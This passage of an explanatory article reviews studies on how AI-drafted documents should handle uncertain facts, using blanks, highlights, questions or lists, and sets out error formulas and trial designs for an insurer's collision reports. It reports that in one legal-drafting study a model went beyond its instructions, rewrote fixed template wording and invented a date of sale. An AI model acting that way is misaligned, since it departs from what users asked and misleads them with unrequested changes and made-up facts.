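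GPT-5 produced these highlights, which were unusually good. It flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. In a smaller follow-up with deliberately wrong labels, accuracy was lower.

The benefit was less clear for professional translators. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers, in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Each of the three kinds of highlight they tested marked most of these errors. But translators who saw highlights were not consistently faster, and how much the highlights helped depended on the language, the type of text and the translator's speed. Only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language, so individual differences could easily have affected the results.

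The outcome was worse when the highlights reflected the model's uncertainty about hard medical questions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Shading individual words to show the model's uncertainty raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but did not improve accuracy. Giving each step of the reasoning its own score made people search the web less often. The researchers suggest that the scores may not have helped because models are often confident when wrong.

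*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes software for finding doubtful passages, warns that when some passages are highlighted, readers may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the rest. The software's uncertainty scores are lowest for the errors a model repeats every time. Flags may also fail to direct attention at all. In a study in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, edited flagged and unflagged sentences of medical summaries at similar rates.

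Readers' background knowledge also matters. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people deal with doubtful passages in long AI answers, found that readers without it became unsure of the text in general, while those with some noticed where the text conflicted with what they knew. A handler who hasn't heard the interviews has nothing to compare with a highlighted "45 mph", so the highlight helps only if it gets them to play the recording.

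### When the model asks

A question can be more precise than a blank. "How fast was Doyle driving before she braked?" specifies which speed the report needs, which "[INSERT speed]" leaves unclear. But the model may generate the wrong questions or mishandle the answers.

Lauritsen and Westermann (2025), in *In With the Old*, tested having GPT-4o, a model well behind current ones, ask for information missing from legal documents. They wrote five flawed versions each of a tenant's complaint, a sale contract and an employment contract. The model compared each version with written requirements and asked for whatever was missing. The researchers supplied the answers, and the model wrote a corrected version.

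The model's questions covered everything that was missing in 14 of the 15 cases. The corrected text met the requirements for all five complaints and four of the five sale contracts, but for only one of the five employment contracts. The employment contract was a template of fixed wording with five slots to fill. The model also produced questions about the start date and the number of seminar days, which the fixed wording already covered, and it often changed that wording. In one case it also mishandled a section that should have appeared only under a certain condition.

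The AI was instructed not to ask for anything beyond the requirements, but it did so for the complaints as well, asking how the tenant had contacted the landlord and whether the landlord had replied. A lawyer might well find both answers useful. The changes to fixed wording are more serious, because a user who has just answered a question about seminar days has no reason to reread the clause about the start date. Ordinary template software avoids this by inserting each answer into its slot and leaving the rest unchanged.

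The one question the model failed to ask was the date of sale for a car. The seller had written only that the buyer would pick it up on 20 December 2024, and the model used that as the date of sale too. Lauritsen and Westermann still count all 15 documents as free of made-up facts, because they looked only for entirely new ones. By the stricter standard for filling in forms, the date of sale is invented, and the seller saw no question or blank that might have exposed it.

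The model also embellished, describing one tenant's ruined computer as "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities". The experiment does not show how well real tenants or sellers would answer, because the researchers knew exactly what each document lacked.

### Who should write the answer in?

Once a person has the missing fact, they can type it into the draft or tell the model to add it. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods with nine eye surgeons in India, who answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons answered each question in three ways: from scratch, by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and by telling the model how to change a draft they couldn't edit themselves. Other surgeons in the study then rated the 432 answers without knowing how they had been written.

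| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the surgeon made changes | 52 seconds | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Surgeons saved time mostly on drafts they didn't change. When they made changes, editing took about as long as writing a new answer, and instructing the model appeared to take longer.

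Instructions also introduced a new kind of error. Five times, the model didn't do what the surgeon had asked. For example, it removed the second sentence when told to remove the third, and it deleted two sentences too many when told to remove everything "from eating onwards". The surgeons could spot and undo these errors because the software coloured every change and kept the earlier versions. Nine of the directly edited answers had informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar and punctuation, while the answers revised by instruction had none. But these faults matter far less than a missing sentence about what to avoid after surgery.

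The raters gave the instructed answers slightly better marks for safety than the directly edited ones. But they didn't know what each surgeon had meant to change, so they might not have noticed if the model had wrongly deleted a sentence.

The surgeons were revising complete drafts rather than filling gaps. Typing in a single missing value seems better than giving an instruction, since it is quick and doesn't change the neighbouring sentences. An instruction is more useful when one correction affects several sentences, as it would if the handler discovered that Doyle had been driving south.

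The study also shows what can happen when a draft supplies a fact the reader already knows. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". If the draft had left the number blank, he would presumably have written two weeks.

### Do lists lead people to the wrong name?

If the right answer is on the list, the handler only has to recognise it. A method called conformal prediction controls how often the list includes it. Software scores every possible answer and lists those above a cut-off. Designers set the cut-off using cases with known answers, so that the list contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. Difficult cases usually get longer lists. In an experiment with 450 people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found such lists improved accuracy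 more than lists of a fixed length.

People who must choose from a list are right with probability c × p, where c is the probability that the list contains the right answer and p is the probability that they pick it when it's there. For example, if c were 0.95 and p were 0.9, they would be right 85.5% of the time. Shortening the list tends to raise p but lowers c.

Adding an "Other" option to a list of choices as a safeguard can make people less accurate. In a study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, 2,751 participants sorted pictures into 16 categories, and those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could go outside it. However, some people who would have been right on their own will get the answer wrong because the list leaves it out. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in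 *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show that designers can limit how often this happens, but that doing so involves a trade-off with overall accuracy.

That result probably doesn't carry over to names. Every picture belonged to one of the 16 categories, but a case file may not contain the right person. If the handler had to decide who drank two glasses of wine at lunch, and the list offered only Doyle, Lund and Amsel, every choice would be wrong, because Lund's wife drank them.

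Many people will choose from a list of faces even when they can reject all of them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a criminal and three faces that software had supposedly identified as possible matches. None was the right person, and participants could answer "none of them". In one task 74% picked a face anyway, and in the other 57% did.

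In the second task, each face came with a randomly assigned detail about the man's past. Of the people who picked someone, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Lund's three claims in two years could have the same effect if they appeared beside his name. The participants were untrained and most did badly on an attention check, so the percentages may not apply to professionals. But Stewart and Kukucka also describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the software's list of possible matches before giving it to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on the top print and more often declared it a match.

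It is less clear whether a list should include scores. In the first of the two face tasks, random confidence scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people chose. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found some benefit in showing a score rather than only a verdict on whether two faces matched (*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*). Accuracy was the same, but people who saw only the verdict leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

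People also use lists in different ways. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes some who decide for themselves and then check whether their answer is listed, and others who consider only the listed options. A designer could encourage the first habit by having the handler enter a name before the list opens, as in the designs that make people answer before they see the AI's suggestion.

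### Which method suits which fact?

If the person already knows the fact, a specific question is probably best, with ordinary software copying the answer into the draft word for word. For example, a police officer knows how he measured a driver's speed, and a surgeon knows when her patients may wash their hair. Showing either of them a likely value first may lead them to accept something they wouldn't have written. A list of choices is reasonable if it covers every possibility, as "left", "right" and "straight on" nearly do for Lund's manoeuvre.

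When somebody has to look up a fact, a way to reach the source matters more than the kind of gap. For Doyle's speed, the best option for the handler would be an empty field that accepts "unknown", placed beside both statements, with each statement linked to its moment in the recording. A highlighted value makes sense when tests on similar documents have shown that the values are usually right and that most of the wrong ones are highlighted. If the missing fact is a name, the list should be in random order and leave out people's histories. It should also include "someone else" and "can't tell", even though "Other" lowered accuracy for pictures, because a wrong name can do more damage than an unanswered question.

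Most of these options don't work when the AI must not learn the fact. The model can't highlight a licence number it has never received, and if it asks for the number in conversation, it learns the answer. Telling the model to "put Peter Lund's name in the second sentence" also reveals the name. That leaves a blank that the person or a program fills in outside the model. The insurer's own software can still ask a question or show a list of names from the key, as long as the answer stays on the insurer's computers. The finished report has to stay there too, because a handler who pastes it back into the model to fix the grammar reveals every name in it.

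## How can the trade between AI errors and human errors be tested?

To find out whether a blank for Doyle's speed prevents more errors than it causes, a designer has to measure a few error rates and put them into a short formula.

### When does a blank leave fewer errors?

Let e be the probability that the AI would fill a field wrongly, and d the share of those errors that the person catches and corrects. If the AI fills the field, the final error rate is e(1 − d). If the system leaves a blank instead, let h be the probability that the person enters something wrong, and u the probability that the field stays empty although the sources contain an answer. The final error rate is then h + u. The blank leaves fewer errors when

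e(1 − d) > h + u, or equivalently e > (h + u) / (1 − d).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that handlers correct 40% of the AI's wrong speeds, enter a wrong speed in 3% of blanks and leave another 1% unfilled. If the AI gets the speed wrong 10% of the time, the full draft leaves 6% of speeds wrong (10% × 0.6), compared with 4% wrong or missing with the blank. If the AI is wrong only 3% of the time, the full draft leaves 1.8% wrong, so the blank more than doubles the errors. The two methods produce equal error rates when the AI is wrong about 6.7% of the time.

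All these rates have to come from the same fields. Blanks tend to fall on the hardest facts, so measuring h on ordinary fields would make blanks look safer than they are. Designers also need to know how often the model would have been wrong in the fields it left blank. They can measure this with a test version that makes the model fill in those fields.

Reviewers sometimes replace a right value with a wrong one, and the formula omits these errors. If handlers did this to 1% of the AI's right values, the full draft's error rate in the first example would rise from 0.06 to about 0.069.

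### How many errors do people catch?

The break-even point depends heavily on d, and estimates of d vary widely. For the doctors with the simulated inbox, d was between 25% and 35%, based on figures from Epocrates.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 45.5%. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

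The last column of the table shows the AI error rate above which leaving blanks for people to fill would produce fewer errors, assuming people fill 4% of them incorrectly.

| Who was checking | Share of errors corrected | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 5% |
| Primary care doctors | 25–35% | 5–6% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 7% |
| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes | 88% | 33% |

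The table can't be used to rank the people because their tasks differ too much. Speech recognition often produces garbled words, which are probably easier to spot than a plausible but wrong rating. The 4% is also invented, and radiologists working without suggestions would surely make more errors than that. But the range shows why an insurer has to measure d with its own handlers and drafts rather than borrow it from another profession.

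*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people checking AI suggestions, found that those who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its errors. A blank would therefore help a trusting handler more than a sceptical one, provided that both fill blanks equally well.

### Putting a price on errors and minutes

An error count gives equal weight to a wrong speed and a wrong weather report. An insurer can instead compare expected costs. For a field that the AI fills, the expected cost is e(1 − d) times the cost of a wrong value, plus the cost of the time spent checking. For a blank, it is h times the cost of a wrong entry, plus u times the cost of a missing one, plus the cost of the time spent finding the answer.

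Suppose a wrong speed costs the insurer £500 on average, and a missing one costs £50 because somebody has to ring the driver. Checking a figure takes 20 seconds and filling a blank takes two minutes, which at £30 an hour comes to 17p and £1. With the earlier error rates, the results are:

| Field | AI wrong | Cost if the AI fills it | Cost if it is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10% of the time | £30.17 | £16.50 |
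| Speed | 3% of the time | £9.17 | £16.50 |
| Weather (£5 if wrong, 50p if missing) | 10% of the time | £0.47 | £1.16 |

Leaving the weather blank prevents as many errors as leaving the speed blank, but each weather error does too little harm to justify the handler's time.

The AI's errors and the handler's may also differ in kind. If the AI's wrong speeds were mostly off by a few miles an hour, while handlers tended to enter the other driver's speed, which cost £1,000 each time, the blank in the first row would cost £31.50 and lose its advantage.

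Time is easy to measure, but researchers often neglect it. *For the record* notes that few studies of voice software measure the burden of editing, and reports a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft note in simulations. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelled videos in 146 seconds on average when AI had already filled in labels, and in 190 seconds when they started from nothing. Leaving a few fields blank would add less time than leaving them all blank, unless the handler has to go back to a recording for each one.

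### Three blanks and forty other facts

Suppose the AI leaves the three riskiest fields in the insurer's collision report blank, and this lowers the error rate in each from 6% to 4%. That prevents an average of 0.06 errors per report. The AI also fills in 40 other facts, each wrong 2% of the time, so the handler has an average of 0.8 errors to find elsewhere in the report. If the blanks make handlers treat the rest of the page as finished, and the share of these errors that they catch falls by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.08 more errors will remain in each report. Overall, the blanks would then add 0.02 errors per report.

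In general, with k blanks and m other facts that are each wrong with probability q, the blanks are worth having when

k[e(1 − d) − (h + u)] > m × q × Δ,

where Δ is the fall in the share of other errors that people catch. In this example, the blanks stop paying once Δ exceeds 7.5 points. If instead they lead handlers to replay the interviews and catch 10 points more of the other errors, Δ is negative and the total saving rises to 0.14 errors per report. A longer draft gives Δ more weight, so it may matter more than anything that happens in the blanks themselves.

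### The nearest thing to a direct trial

No published trial appears to have given people the same written draft with and without blanks. The closest is a medical experiment that used separate predictions instead of a text. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of hospital patients who were short of breath. The cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these, or something else. The clinicians had to decide on a treatment for each of the three conditions.

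All 259 clinicians began with three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 of them to see an AI's scores for all three conditions in six more cases. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that a message saying that the model "defers to you" replaced any that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. The table shows how clinicians did on these 28.

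| | No AI | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the patient didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions recovered less than half of the accuracy that clinicians lost by seeing them. It eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Missed treatment rose from 31% with no AI to 42%, a statistically significant increase.

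Measuring h on people working alone can be misleading. A designer who did so here would have expected an error rate of 38% in the blanks, 12 points lower than when the predictions were shown. The actual rate was 45%, which is 5 points lower. Even this smaller improvement is uncertain, because Jabbour and colleagues tested each AI group against the cases without AI, not against the other group, and the margins of error are wide. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with them.

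People evidently drew conclusions from the gap. Before starting, clinicians in the withheld group had to correctly identify what the message meant, which was that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it to mean the condition was absent, or that clinicians thought more readily of the conditions with scores. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice and by 2 among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference properly. In the collision report, a handler who sees "[INSERT injuries]" might likewise be too quick to write "none".

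The experiment favors blanks in one way, because no real system can identify which of its predictions are wrong. It also does not measure Δ, because the main results cover only the withheld predictions. For a long report, the most important question is whether clinicians checked the visible predictions more carefully.

A much larger experiment gives less support for withholding answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with or without seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. In the main comparison, 2,000 people judged 40 statements each. When people decided every case, they got 72.3% right with the estimate and 68.9% without it. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, overall accuracy was 74.9% if people saw the AI's estimate for their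 cases and 74.7% if they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The second arrangement resembles a draft with gaps, and there the blank had no effect on accuracy, although hiding confident answers reduced it. For an uncertain fact, the choice between a blank and a visible estimate may therefore depend on how each affects time and the surrounding text. Those effects remain unknown because each statement stood alone. When people decided every case, they spent about 45 seconds on each with the estimate and about four seconds longer without it.

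The AI in this experiment was GPT-4o. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that people would still do better than the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 13.9% of statements, but only slightly. As e falls, some fields that were once worth leaving blank may no longer be, so an insurer should repeat the calculation whenever it changes models.

### Four versions of the same report

A proper trial would give handlers the same interviews and, in three of the four groups, drafts with the same sentences.

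| Version | What the handler receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Full draft | A value in every field | Measures d |
| Marked draft | The same values, with doubtful ones highlighted | Shows whether a warning works as well as a blank |
| Draft with blanks | Placeholders instead of the doubtful values | Measures h and u |
| No AI | The recordings and an empty page | Shows what handlers achieve alone |

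The system's own rule should choose the doubtful fields, so that the trial puts blanks where they would appear in real use. The placeholders also need careful wording, because a good idea might fail the trial if they are badly worded. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to spot animals in photographs from wildlife cameras, and found that the message announcing that the AI had deferred affected their accuracy.

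Researchers need to know the right answer for every field. They could script the interviews themselves, which gives exact answers but less realistic material. If they use real cases, experts need to establish the answers first, as when Jabbour and colleagues had at least four physicians review each patient's record. The right answer for some fields should be "unknown", because otherwise the trial would reward guessing.

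Measuring Δ requires planting the same errors outside the blanks in all three AI versions of the drafts. Some should be in the same sentence as a blank and others a page away, and they should include missing facts as well as wrong ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. People may find omissions just as hard to catch, in which case a trial that planted only wrong facts would overestimate how well they check.

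Each type of error should appear in several different reports. Ghosh and colleagues used each type in only one writing task, so they couldn't have told a hard error from a hard task. Planting errors more often than they naturally occur could also put people on their guard. *Bias in the Loop* is somewhat reassuring on this point, because it found that the AI's error rate on the first three screens made little difference to how well people performed afterwards.

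Wrong-entity errors will be rare unless the test cases include details that are easy to confuse, such as Janet and Joan Doyle, two files that each have a [PERSON_2], or a speed before braking next to a speed at impact. Other cases can come from real messages. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tested on messages from patients sometimes mistook a patient who mentioned a spouse for a relative writing on the patient's behalf.

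The trial should randomly assign each handler to one version and keep them on it. A handler who has seen blanks in one report may read the next full draft differently, which would make the versions harder to compare. Agarwal and colleagues instead had everyone work under every arrangement in random order, because that design needs fewer people. They then checked the results using only the first arrangement each person worked under. An insurer with few handlers could do the same.

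Scorers should check the finished reports against the answer key without knowing which version each handler used. This is feasible, since the supervisors in the 2026 blind review of police reports could not tell which ones involved AI. A leftover "[INSERT speed]" would reveal the version, so software should count such placeholders and replace them with a neutral mark before scoring.

### What to count

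The scorers need definitions of each kind of error before they begin. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of AI-written documents for patients leaving hospital, sets out seven categories in advance, including factual errors, omissions and contradictions. But the treating physician records the errors, so any the physician overlooks won't be counted. A trial of blanks has to count the errors physicians overlook, which is another reason to use separate scorers with a key.

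| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Lund's name where Doyle's belongs |
| Wrong value | 54 miles an hour instead of 45 |
| Invented answer | A speed where the interviews don't establish one |
| Blank deleted | The sentence closes up and no longer mentions speed |
| Blank unfilled | "[INSERT speed]" is still in the finished report |
| Error missed elsewhere | Lund still turns left |
| New error | The handler changes a right fact to a wrong one |
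| Time | Minutes from opening the draft to finishing the report |

The main result should be the total harm from errors in the finished report, because the blanks could improve one row and worsen another. This total is also the only fair way to compare the AI versions with reports written without AI, which contain no seeded errors to catch.

Researchers should register their main outcome in advance and report it first. Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome but put treatment accuracy in the body of their paper. The two showed similar trends, so this probably did no harm, but in another study the same switch could hide a disappointing result.

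Questionnaires can't replace counting errors. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found that people considered a system that left ambiguous items unlabelled just as competent and trustworthy as one that labelled everything. This should reassure anyone who fears that blanks look like failure, but it also means that trust ratings may not distinguish a design that prevents errors from one that doesn't.

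### How many handlers would it take?

Suppose the insurer wants to detect a fall in the error rate from 4% of fields with the full draft to 2% with blanks. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of fields needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

If each handler completes 20 reports with three of these fields in each, the trial needs 19 handlers per version before correcting for repeated results from the same person. The correction is needed because 60 fields from one handler provide less information than 60 fields from 60 people, since a careless handler is careless repeatedly. The standard method multiplies the number of fields by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of fields per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With ρ at 0.05, a plausible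 but invented figure, the multiplier is 3.95. Each version then needs about 4,500 fields, or 75 handlers, and all four versions need 300 handlers. An insurer that can't spare that many could drop the marked draft and the version without AI and still answer the main question.

The same 75 handlers would probably be enough to measure Δ. The blanks in the earlier example no longer gave a net benefit when detection fell by 7.5 points. Researchers need about 640 seeded errors per version to notice a fall from 40% to 32.5%, or 1,250 after the same kind of correction. One seeded error in each report would supply 1,500.

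Wrong names are harder to test because they are rare. If handlers put the wrong person in 0.5% of fields and the better design halves that, the trial needs about 9,400 fields per version even before the correction. Look-alikes make the error common enough to study, but the results then show only which version is safer, not how often handlers would name the wrong person in ordinary work.

The analysis also has to allow for some reports being harder than others. Jabbour and colleagues used a statistical model with separate terms for the clinician, the patient and the condition. The video-labelling study modelled time similarly, with terms for the person and the video, and used the logarithm of the time, which keeps a few very slow sessions from dominating the average.

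### What a working system has to record

Once a system is in use, its logs can provide some of these numbers at little cost. For each report, the insurer would need to keep:

- the interviews, the original draft and the finished report
- the versions of the model and its instructions, and the rule that created each blank
- each entry and each deletion, with the person responsible and the time
- whether the handler opened the source before filling the blank
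- any later correction, and who discovered the mistake

Researchers can count deleted placeholders if the first draft is kept, as California's SB 524 requires of police. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* takes the same approach in medicine, comparing AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. The version of the instructions given to the model also matters, because small changes can alter people's behaviour. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* examined logs from a New York health system, where use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as staff refined the instructions.

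Logs can also show some near misses. If a handler enters Lund's name and replaces it with Doyle's a minute later, the first entry was probably a mistake, much as when a doctor retracts an order and re-enters it for another patient.

When the system leaves an uncertain fact blank, it can store the value the model would have entered without showing it to the handler. Comparing these hidden values with the right answers gives the current e for the blank fields, so the insurer can tell when a better model has made a blank unnecessary. This doesn't work for a licence number that the model must never receive.

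Logs can't show whether an entry is right, so somebody has to compare a random sample of finished reports with the recordings, including reports nobody has complained about. Logs also can't replace random assignment when people choose which drafts to use, as the clinicians studied by Chen and colleagues did. An insurer could avoid this problem by introducing blanks for a randomly chosen half of its handlers first and auditing reports from both halves.

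The logs contain names, and masking them only partly protects patients. Gleason and colleagues built a test environment inside their institution's firewall, where staff could try out AI on 6,941 patient messages without touching live medical records. In a manual check, their masking software had caught 95.1% of identifying details, and they still treated every masked message as if it could identify the patient.
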